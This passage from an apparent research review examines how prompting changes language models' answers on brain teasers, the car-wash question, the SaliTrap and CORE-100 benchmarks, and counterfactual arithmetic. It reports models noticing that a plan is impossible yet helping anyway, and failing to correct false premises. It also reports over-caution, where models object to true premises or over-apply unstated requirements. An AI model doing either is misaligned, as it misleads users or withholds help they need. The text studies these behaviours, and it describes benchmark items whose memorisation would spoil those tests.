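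A drop would make sense, though, because a solver who rejects one commonsense assumption still needs the rest of common sense. One puzzle in Mathur and colleagues' prompt describes a hard-working farmer who is the son of a lazy farmer, although the lazy farmer isn't his father. The lazy farmer is his mother. A solver has to question the assumption that farmers are men, but still needs the commonsense fact that a parent who isn't a father is a mother. The instruction "You must not use commonsense" doesn't specify which assumption to reject.

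### What examples and training did

Worked examples had larger effects than instructions in several of the contest experiments. Sadeghi and colleagues searched the training set for the three puzzles most similar to each test puzzle and put them in the prompt. GPT-3.5's score rose from 72.5% to 85%, and it was the same with all three descriptions of the task, so in this experiment, at least, an instruction added nothing to a good set of examples.

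It's less clear what the model learned from them. If the test and training puzzles share tricks, as the organisers expected, seeing a similar puzzle gives away much of the answer. For example, the puzzle about the pilot's aeroplane helps solve the one about the cowboy's horse.

Saravanan and Wilson added one example riddle to their task description, choosing either the most or the least similar from a collection of 3,899. On sentence puzzles, GPT-4's score rose from 64.5% to 80.9% with a similar riddle and to 82.5% with a dissimilar one. An unrelated riddle can't have revealed the trick, so it is hard to tell why it helped. Perhaps it showed GPT-4 what kind of answer was acceptable, or just what format to use.

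The small open models in the same study behaved differently. Their best score rose from 38.3% to 63.3% with a similar riddle, but fell to 34.5% with a dissimilar one. The riddles came from riddles.com, also a source for BRAINTEASER, so the "most similar" riddle could sometimes have been the test puzzle itself, with its answer attached, which may explain the gain.

Asking for a chain of thought helped some models and hurt others. In the same study, it raised GPT-3.5's score on sentence puzzles from 47.7% to 72.2% but lowered Gemini Pro's from 75.3% to 67.1%. These models came out before developers routinely trained models to reason at length, so the results don't transfer to current models.

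Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, produced some of the contest's best scores. Ghashami and Mishra (2024), in *Augmenting Lateral Thinking in Language Models with Humor and Riddle Data*, trained DeBERTaV3, a small model by today's standards, on the contest's puzzles, and it got 88.3% of the sentence puzzles right. Adding riddles and jokes to the training data raised this to 92.5%, roughly the human score. Adding two datasets of ordinary commonsense questions made the model worse, much as commonsense training had done to RoBERTa in the original BRAINTEASER study.

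Fine-tuning doesn't always work. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the much larger Mixtral on around 1,000 puzzles, it scored 21% on word puzzles and 26% on sentence puzzles, no better than guessing. Ghashami and Mishra's result shows that a model can learn from solved examples to pick unusual answers. Because fine-tuning changes the model itself, the result doesn't show whether a user can get such answers just by asking.

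### Tests since 2024

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have cleanly tested how telling a model to ignore common sense, expect a trick or list several readings affects its performance on lateral-thinking puzzles. The closest studies test something a little different.

Han and colleagues did compare prompts on the same model, but they told it to be rigorous and avoid brute force. Sharma and colleagues compared prompts on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but they tested the effect of removing hints. Forty of their 255 puzzles came with hints from the puzzle setter. Removing these lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score on those 40 puzzles by 10.5 points and Opus 5.5's by 15. Nearly all the loss was on puzzles with two or more hints. On puzzles with one hint, neither model's score changed by more than 4.8 points, which was probably a single puzzle.

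So even current models benefit from information about the answer, at least when they get enough of it. But this doesn't show that encouraging them to look for the answer would help, since a reasoning model may already try several readings of a puzzle without being asked.

The SimpleBench leaderboard doesn't measure the effect of warning models about tricks, although SimpleBench lists trick questions as one of its main categories. According to Epoch AI, models take the test five times with a standard prompt, part of which is meant to make older models reason step by step. The leaderboard therefore has no scores without the prompt for comparison. The prompt also asks for the most realistic answer, which pushes models towards common sense.

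The closest experiment to listing several readings is an old one in which Saravanan and Wilson asked models to imagine three experts solving a word puzzle. The experts share their thoughts one step at a time, and any expert who notices a mistake drops out. They report no significant improvement. Their example output suggests one reason, which is that the imagined experts may all read the question in the same way. Asked about a family in which each of six daughters has one brother, the model wrote three short contributions that all led to the same answer.

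Practical advice on prompting often recommends warning the model about tricks. Mayne, in *Mini Prompts for Trick Questions and Nonsense Inputs*, suggests telling the model that it will be judged on its ability to "answer real questions and detect trick questions". One of his examples asks why it's important to eat socks after meditating, which some models used to answer earnestly. Mayne reports that the instruction works, but this is one person's experience. Unlike the contest prompts, his instruction tells the model to expect both kinds of question, so the model has less reason to treat everything as a trick.

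A new test would also need harder puzzles. GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score on the original contest puzzles in 2024, so current models would have little room to improve with an instruction. The Puzzling Stack Exchange set is more suitable because GPT-6.1 Sol still fails about a quarter of it. Sharma and colleagues have already measured how much the scores vary between identical runs, which would help separate an instruction's effect from chance.

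### Instructions that forbid assumptions

Some researchers have tried the opposite, getting models to answer the literal question rather than rely on remembered tricks. The main example is *PHANTOM RECALL*, the October 2025 study of 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The researchers wrote a prompt that forbids outside knowledge, memorised solutions, assumptions about anything the puzzle doesn't state, and "standard" interpretations unless the puzzle spells them out.

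All five open models they tested did better on the altered puzzles with this prompt.

| Model | Usual prompt | Prompt with prohibitions | Extra puzzles right, out of 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 49.7% | 56.4% | 10 |
| Phi | 32.2% | 38.3% | 9 |
| Llama | 30.9% | 35.6% | 7 |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% | 15 |
| Mistral | 22.1% | 27.5% | 8 |

These gains are modest but more consistent than anything from the contest. Together, the models solved 49 more puzzles out of 745 attempts, and no model did worse. The researchers report an improvement of about 10% for closed models but don't give the individual scores.

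The cause of the gains is less certain because the prohibitions were part of a much longer prompt. The prompt also tells the model to read the problem twice, list the given information, solve it step by step, check each step, then reread the question and confirm that the answer fits. The model may also reply that it can't solve the puzzle because information is missing. Reading twice could be enough to reveal that a familiar puzzle has changed, even without a ban on outside knowledge. The researchers say the procedure and the prohibitions worked better together than either did alone, but they give no figures for either alone.

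The marking could also have affected the scores. In one place the researchers say they counted an answer as correct only if its text exactly matched the solution, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and in another they say they used a model to judge whether the meaning matched. If exact matching contributed to these scores, a prompt that produces tidier answers would raise them without improving reasoning.

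Two of the altered puzzles show why such a prompt might help in one case and not in another. In the first, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". If they all walk clockwise, they can't collide head-on, so the probability of a collision is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 75%, which is correct for the famous version, where each ant picks its direction at random. One model wrote that it was interpreting the sentence as "randomly pick a direction". A prompt that bans standard interpretations targets this mistake.

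The second puzzle is another version of the riddle about lions that haven't eaten for three days. Here the other two rooms hold a fireplace of raging fires and trained shooters with loaded guns. The models chose the lions, claiming the animals would be dead or too weak to attack. The intended answer is the room with the fire, because the fire is in a fireplace. Reaching that answer takes the outside knowledge that a fireplace keeps a fire contained and that lions can survive three days without food. A model that strictly obeyed the ban could use neither fact. Models presumably don't apply the ban that strictly, which may be why it does no obvious harm.

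The study also compares what it calls thinking and non-thinking versions of ChatGPT. On the altered puzzles, o3 got 59.7% right and GPT-4o got 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. But these are separate models with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The same is true of the study's comparisons of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash and of Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To measure what reasoning adds, the researchers would have had to switch it on and off in one model.

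### Trying the instruction where it shouldn't apply

None of these experiments shows whether an instruction made a model better at choosing between commonsense and unconventional readings. The contest teams tested their instructions only on brain teasers, where a model that always looked for an unconventional reading could lose points for it only on the few questions whose answer was "None of the above". No team reported results for those questions separately.

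Sadeghi and colleagues tested one model on ordinary questions, but after training it rather than after giving it an instruction. They fine-tuned Zephyr on explanations linking riddles to their possible answers, then gave it 150 questions from each of two commonsense tests. Its scores rose from 38% to 46% on one and from 31.3% to 36% on the other. The training didn't make Zephyr worse at everyday reasoning, but gains of 12 and seven questions are too small to show an improvement.

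*PHANTOM RECALL* has the opposite gap. It reports the effect of its prohibitions only on the altered puzzles, although the 25 originals were available. Most models do very well on famous originals, so any harm from the new prompt should have been easy to see. A model that stops making standard assumptions might start answering that a solvable puzzle lacks information, and the prompt gives it a phrase for that answer.

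Not all the altered puzzles have plain answers either. In one, a man calls his dog across a river on a hot, rainy day, and the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting "a single fur wet". The river can't be frozen in that weather, and the intended answer is that the dog is bald. This takes as big a lateral step as the original puzzle. A separate score for such puzzles would have shown whether the prohibitions hinder unusual readings, but the researchers give only the total.

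A better test could reuse the riddles from the experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, adding "look for an unusual meaning", "take the question literally" or a neutral sentence to the prompt. Thirty pairs are too few to detect small effects but should be enough for large ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, got most of the altered riddles wrong, so an instruction that improved its judgement could raise its score substantially.

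## Everyday questions with an unstated requirement: do prompts improve judgement or only move the default answer?

Nobody seems to have run that test on riddles, but one team has run a similar test on everyday questions like the one about the car wash. Only one of the team's twelve comparisons clearly showed a prompt making a model better at judging when an unstated requirement applied, and the gain was small. Other researchers have found that prompts raise scores on such questions a lot, but they tested only questions where the requirement matters, so a model that over-applied it lost no points.

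The instructions in these studies also differ from the ones for riddles. They mostly ask a model to use more common sense, by checking what a plan needs before recommending it.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. After the question went viral, Wunderlich put it to 53 models for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On a single try, 42 models chose walking. Over ten tries each, only five models chose driving every time, and 33 never chose it.

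Some of the right answers came with reasons that had nothing to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar model chose driving on the first try because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument in all ten later tries but chose walking each time.

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people defended the models by calling the question unclear. Their objection is reasonable, since asking whether to walk implies that walking might work, perhaps because the car is already there. When a survey company gave the same choice to 10,000 people, only 71.5% chose driving, and just seven of the 53 models chose it more often than that over ten tries. But the models that chose walking rarely mentioned where the car might be. They wrote about saving time and fuel, so they don't seem to have interpreted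 the question differently.

An IBM scientist suggested that the failing models were mostly small or had reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results fit this only loosely, because the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time and GPT-5.2 never was. Another IBM scientist said that models have now learned the example from the internet. If so, the original question is now a poor test, like a famous riddle.

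### Making the model state the task first

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested six system prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each 20 times with the distance set at 100 metres. One used STAR, a framework from job-interview coaching, to make the model write down the situation, task, action and result in that order.

| System prompt | Runs that recommended driving |
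|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

The role apparently included an instruction to think carefully and consider all relevant factors, which had no effect by itself. STAR seems to have helped because the model describes the task before making its recommendation, and the wording of that description can influence what follows. In all 17 successful runs with the role and STAR, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there.

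Jo didn't test an ordinary request to think step by step, so we can't tell whether naming the task matters or whether writing almost anything before the answer would have helped. The comparison with added facts is also weaker evidence than it looks for Jo's conclusion that structure helps more than information. The added facts were that the user drives a Honda Civic, is at home and has parked the car in the driveway. Most readers would have assumed as much, and the facts didn't include the requirement that the car be at the car wash.

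After each failure, Jo asked the model how the car would get washed if the user walked. With no system prompt, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. This is close to the evidence that would support the suppression explanation, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. However, the question practically gives the answer away.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), shows how fragile a prompt's effect can be. Given the short STAR prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 20 runs and then in another 100. When Jo put STAR inside the system prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which runs to more than 60 lines, the score fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

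Jo blames instructions in the long prompt such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion before it reasons. In one response, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through STAR, and ended by telling the user to drive. But that response came from a separate trial, and the main results suggest a different problem. In the condition that scored 0%, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there. The long prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, and either instruction could have left too little room for reasoning.

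The perfect score with STAR alone may not be due to STAR either. Jo never ran Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, and the newer model might have recommended driving anyway. In both studies driving was always the right answer, so neither could have detected a prompt that made models recommend driving even when that was wrong.

### SaliTrap

Other prompts produced the same kind of improvement in a much larger test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions that each ask for help with a plan that can't work. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand by carrying it in an open funnel. The question gives the worker's walking speed, the load limit and the cost per trip, then asks how many trips to make. The right response is to point out that the sand would run out of the funnel. In another, a shopper wants to pay a supermarket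 with tokens from an amusement park.

A response passes only if it identifies the problem and doesn't help with the plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because they chose the questions for their difficulty. Four strong models took turns attempting each draft question. The researchers kept drafts that caused a failure and rewrote the ones that were too easy to hide the problem better. All four models were also among the 12 in the final test.

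Some of the questions are also debatable. In one, a student who has just failed an exam plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise the old score. Taken literally, the plan is impossible. But the student also mentions the fee for a retake, so a helpful reader might assume the student plans to take the exam again. A model that answered on that assumption would probably be marked wrong.

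#### Noticing the problem and helping anyway

In many failures, the model noticed the problem early and still carried out the request. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the questions. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models correct false claims less often when the claims are part of a routine request, such as explaining why GPT-4 reached 10 trillion parameters.

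Wu and colleagues overstate how often GLM-5.1 went ahead after recognising the problem. They report 86.2%, but their calculation leaves out every response in which it recognised the problem and declined. Including those responses lowers the figure to about 56%.

To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers took the cases in which four models had noticed the problem but gone ahead anyway, and asked again in three ways. One prompt suggested that the plan might be impossible, another stated that it was, and the third dropped the story and asked only about the underlying fact. When asked only about the fact, the models passed in 90–97% of cases. When the prompt only suggested that the plan might be impossible, three models passed in about 90% of cases or more, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed in only 60.1%.

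Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the story suppresses knowledge the models already have. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because they asked again only about cases in which the model's first response had already shown that knowledge. Testing the idea would have required asking again about the cases in which a model never mentioned the problem.

#### Three instructions that raised scores

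The researchers then tried three instructions on the whole set with two models.

| Instruction | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check that the tools and conditions can do the job, and stop if they can't | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| First state whether the plan is feasible, then either stop or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Warning that the question may contain an impossible premise | 47.8% | 34.7% |

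These gains of 18 to 31 points are too large to be due to chance on 1,145 questions. The first two instructions have a built-in advantage, since they tell the model to stop if the plan can't work, and stopping is part of what earns a pass. The warning doesn't tell the model to stop, but it still added more than 21 points for both models.

With the first instruction, GLM-5.1 completely overlooked the problem in only 0.4% of its responses, down from 27.1%. It still failed about 42% of the questions, mostly, it seems, because it noticed the problem and helped anyway or noticed it too late. So the instruction was much better at getting the model to notice the problem than to act on it.

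SaliTrap has no feasible questions. Wu and colleagues could have written a version in which the worker carries the sand in a bucket, and checked whether the model still calculated the number of trips.

The omission matters because most real questions don't rest on a false assumption. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) looked at 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found that only about 13 did. It also found that methods for catching false assumptions tend to make models object to true ones, and that simply answering the question worked best when the assumption was true.

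If an instruction fixed 30% of the responses to those 13 questions, it would add about four right answers. It would do more harm than good if it also caused false objections to more than about 4.5% of the other 87. Plans as impossible as carrying sand in a funnel are presumably rarer than ordinary false assumptions, so for them the acceptable rate of false objections would be even lower.

### How a requirement shifts the answer

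Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, supply the missing half of the test. They began by measuring how strongly seven open models preferred walking or driving as the distance changed. For each prompt they calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

where P is the probability that the model gives that answer. A positive score favours walking, a negative one favours driving, and zero means that the model is evenly split.

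The researchers used trips to a car wash and a coffee shop at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The sensible answer for the coffee shop depends on the distance, but for the car wash it is always to drive. A model that fully took the requirement into account would therefore have a flat line below zero for the car wash.

In every model, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as the preference for walking to get coffee. The unstated need to bring the car only shifted the models towards driving by making them favour it more at every distance.

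A model can get the question right because its default preference for walking is weak, even if the requirement affects it no more than it affects a model that gets the question wrong. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking, and +4.9 for the car wash, or about 134 to 1. The requirement cut the odds by a factor of 33, but walking was still far ahead. GPT-OSS-120B scored +0.9 for coffee, or about 2.5 to 1 for walking, and −2.1 for the car wash, or about 8 to 1 for driving. The requirement cut its odds of walking by a factor of only 20, but that was enough because the model had barely preferred walking to begin with.

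The method records the model's preference for the next word without letting it reason first, so it may not predict a model's answer after reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six wordings of this question but chose it in only one of Wunderlich's ten tries.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. Those ratios came partly from an extreme change in distance, from 100 metres to 100 kilometres. When the researchers used vaguer wording, the ratio for one model fell from 9.2 to 1.2. The current version treats the ratios only as a rough ranking.

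Models also handled some other requirements much better. When asked how to get a large purchase home, four of the six models tested respected the requirement at every distance.

### The 500-prompt test

To cover more situations, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. Each prompt has a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, and most have an unstated requirement that conflicts with it. For example, the object may have to be at the destination, or the shop may not offer the service. The prompts include 142 basic questions and 141 versions rewritten to remove the requirement, such as one about picking up a gift card from the car wash.

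The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models and counted a model as correct on a prompt only if all ten answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 74.6%. Twelve of the models did worse on the rewritten versions than on the basic questions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got 81.7% of the basic questions right but only 46.8% of the rewritten ones.

That looks like severe over-application, but the rewriting wasn't careful enough to prove it. The two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and the rewriting often changed much more than the requirement. A language model also marked the answers, and people agreed with its marks less often on the rewritten versions. The current paper therefore uses HOB only to show the range of the problem and bases its conclusions on a stricter test.

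### A hundred matched pairs

The stricter test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of questions. Each pair has an active version, where the unstated requirement applies, and a removed version, where a small edit takes it away. The edit changes the length by at most two words and keeps the same goal and two possible answers. In an invented example, the active version could ask whether to carry a sofa home on foot, and the removed version could ask the same about a cushion.

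Five annotators from a trained pool of 22 rated each version, and at least four had to prefer the intended answer. This removed some questions whose answers had seemed obvious. For instance, many jewellers do replace watch batteries, and household bleach can treat a swimming pool. HOB's original pair about the car wash and the gift card also failed, even after a rewrite.

Li and colleagues ran each question seven times on ten models in July 2026. They summarised the answers with two rates:

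- pA is how often the model chooses the answer that respects the requirement when the requirement applies.
- pR is how often it chooses that same answer when the requirement is gone.

Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

S is 1 for a model that gets every question right and 0 for one that gives the same answer to both versions of every pair.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates. The success rate on the removed versions is 1 − pR, so

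balanced accuracy = (pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Claude Opus 4.6 respected the requirement in all of its answers to the active questions (pA = 1.00) and in 18% of its answers to the removed questions (pR = 0.18), where the requirement no longer existed. Its selectivity was therefore 0.82, and its balanced accuracy was (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. A score based on the active questions alone would be perfect because it would leave out the errors on the removed questions.

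| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Qwen3-32B on the active questions, but ranked below it on the pairs because it over-applied the requirements more often.

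People also sometimes chose the requirement-respecting answer when the requirement had been removed. They did so on about 10% of those versions during the validation, which included questions the researchers later dropped. Their selectivity was 0.87, about the same as that of the best models.

Selectivity weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a user might not. Someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas someone who walks to have a car washed has to go home and get the car. In cases like this, a model that leans towards the safer answer may serve people better than one would expect from its selectivity.

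Questions where an object has to be present were the hardest, with an average pA of 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for every other type. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every active question of this type right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right.

Stating the requirement helped the models that tended to miss it. It raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than adding an irrelevant clause of similar length did. This comparison is a better test of added information than Jo's facts about the parked Honda, and it shows that the right information can help a lot. But a user who knows which requirement to state probably doesn't need the model's advice.

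### What prompts did to the pairs

Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, and break the goal down into the steps or resources it needs. They preregistered these twelve comparisons, recording in advance what they would test. They also tested a fourth instruction, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable and to check whether its answer would still work. They kept this one separate because it comes close to describing the test itself.

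The table gives the change in selectivity compared with the same model without an instruction.

| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine it were absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |

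Only one of the twelve preregistered results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling DeepSeek R1, already one of the most selective models, to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.041, or roughly four pairs in a hundred. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056, but that result was not significant after the correction.

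Of the four instructions, the one to list the conditions follows most directly from the suppression explanation, but it did nothing useful for GPT-5.4. Accuracy on the active questions rose by only 0.4 points, while over-application rose by 4.9. The model still got about 8% of the active questions wrong, mostly those that require an object to be present, and none of the four instructions fixed these errors. Li and colleagues are therefore only partly right that GPT-5.4 had little room to improve on the active questions.

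Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that something was absent raised its over-application by 0.31 but barely changed its accuracy on the active questions, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. R1 apparently began to answer as though the resource really were missing.

#### An average that hid a loss

The instruction to list the conditions had looked much better on HOB, and an earlier version of the paper presented it as a remedy. The results are more complicated when the prompts are separated by type.

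| Model | All 500 prompts | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

With the instruction, Llama 4 Scout answered 33 more prompts correctly, raising its overall score by 6.6 points. It gained 42 on the rewritten versions and about five on the remaining types, but lost 14 on the basic questions, which the instruction was meant to help with. The overall score therefore rose even though Llama accounted for hidden requirements less often.

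The instruction still improved Llama's judgement as measured by balanced accuracy, the average of its two scores, which rose from 47.7% to 57.6%. Llama had been answering as if there were requirements where none existed, and the instruction reduced this mistake by far more than it increased the opposite one. The improvement is uncertain, though, because HOB's pairs are poorly matched and Li and colleagues didn't test the instruction on Llama with the matched pairs.

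GPT-5.4 improved on both types in HOB, which conflicts with its loss of selectivity on the matched pairs. The researchers can't say which difference between the two tests is responsible. It may be the scoring, because HOB counts a prompt as correct only when all ten answers are right. An instruction that makes a model more consistent can therefore raise its score considerably even if its average accuracy changes little.

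The earlier version of the paper also reports results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with its reasoning mode switched off. The model's overall HOB score fell from 74.6% to 58.4%, but rose to 71.2% when it was told to list the conditions. This suggests that such instructions help mainly by making a model do what it would otherwise do while reasoning. That would fit the big gain in Jo's first study, if Sonnet 4.5 was answering without extended reasoning, and the tiny gains for DeepSeek R1, which always reasons first. But the Gemini scores combine all types of prompt, so they may hide the same kind of trade-off as Llama's did.

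### Why SaliTrap and the pairs disagree

Wu and colleagues conclude that simple instructions can largely correct the problem, while Li and colleagues found that hardly any of the instructions they tested improved selectivity. Both sets of measurements can be right because the two studies measured different things.

The models started from very different baselines. Wu and colleagues tested their instructions on models that passed 13% and 26% of the questions. The four models that Li and colleagues used already got 87–100% of the active questions right. Li and colleagues' instructions could therefore have raised selectivity substantially only by reducing over-application, which none of them asked the model to do.

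The format matters at least as much. SaliTrap lets a model write a full response, so it can notice the problem and still help. An instruction to stop can fix that. CORE-100 makes the model pick one of two answers, which rules out this failure but also prevents any useful caveat or question. The two tests rank the same models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model on the CORE-100 pairs but passed only 14.4% of the SaliTrap questions, while GPT-5.4 came ninth out of ten on the pairs and fourth out of 12 on SaliTrap.

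Whether SaliTrap's instructions improved judgement depends on how many feasible plans they would cause a model to reject. The best one added 31 points for GLM-5.1. If it increased false objections by as much as the instruction to imagine something absent increased DeepSeek R1's over-application, the gain in selectivity would disappear. If the increase was closer to the five points or less that the preregistered instructions caused, most of the gain would remain. The smaller increase seems more likely, since SaliTrap's instructions tell the model to judge whether the plan is feasible, not to imagine that it isn't. But they are more suspicious in tone than a request to list conditions, and nobody has measured their effect on feasible plans.

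Neither study supports a general claim about prompting. Each tried only one wording of each instruction. One study tested two models and the other tested four, with no model in both. Wu and colleagues wrote their questions in Chinese and used a language model to mark long responses, and its marks weren't entirely stable. DeepSeek V4 Pro completely overlooked the problem in 51.8% of responses in the main test but in 43.0% when the researchers ran it again without an instruction, although its pass rate changed by only a point.

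Li and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using a forced choice, but their questions are only in English, and the same people set the human standard and decided which questions to keep. By July 2026, models may also have learned the car-wash question from the internet, which could have raised their scores on similar active questions. None of these studies tested the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable, which may miss fewer requirements.

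## Instructions to set aside facts or habits: made-up rules, unbelievable premises and changed problems

A prompt can state the unusual reading, for example by saying that a sum is in base 9 or that all fish live in trees. The model then only has to reason from that reading, whereas in the cowboy puzzle it also has to find the reading itself. Models do this well when one simple step is enough. They have done much worse when they have to apply a new rule throughout a calculation, or when the problem looks like a famous one but has a different answer.

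The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, looked for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One task gave familiar symbols new meanings, for instance by redefining π as 462 and asking for its first digit. The right answer is 4, but a model that relies on stored knowledge answers 3. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports the organisers' explanation that larger models tend to fall back on their training text when a task contradicts it.

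### Arithmetic in base 9

In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of 27 + 62. The right-hand column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is nine again, so the answer is 100. A model that ignores the instruction and adds in base 10 answers 89.

Wu and colleagues (not the team behind SaliTrap) built 11 tasks of this kind, each with a usual version and a version with a changed rule. In one, models ran programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. In others, they judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or wrote code to draw a house upside down. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did consistently worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, some scores fell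 from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

A model could fail because it hasn't understood the rule, so the researchers also asked an easier question under the same rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (it is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the main task. In the drawing task, where the picture had to be upside down, the check was to add a line at the picture's top, which would then appear at the bottom. GPT-4 correctly put the line at the bottom but drew the house upright.

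Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This fits the frequency explanation. Worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10, but even 16 examples didn't close it for bases 9, 11 and 16. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped, although it made PaLM 2 worse at adding in bases 10 and 16.

Some of the changed tasks may be harder than the originals. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and people would be slower at it too. Wu and colleagues reply that people would solve the tasks with enough time, but they didn't test any people. The models they tested are also very old now. By 2024, OpenAI's o1 had closed much of the performance gap between common and rare ciphers, and today's leading models can almost certainly add in base 9.

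Smaller models still had the problem in 2025, when *Rethinking RL Evaluation* tested two models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. On problems with rules that contradict the facts, the score of the model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and that of the model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The larger model lost about the same share of its score as the smaller one, a little under half.

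A model that gives one wrong answer may still be able to apply the rule. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models a set of problems in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they eventually solved.

### Judging logic without judging truth

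A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. It is valid if the premises guarantee the conclusion, whether or not they are true. For example, it is valid to argue that all fish live in trees and salmon are fish, so salmon live in trees. An invalid argument can have a sensible conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives this example: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The essay writers could all be non-students, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

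People are much less likely to accept the same argument when it concludes that some students are professors. Psychologists call this belief bias. It is one kind of content effect, in which a problem's subject matter influences how well someone reasons about its logic. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

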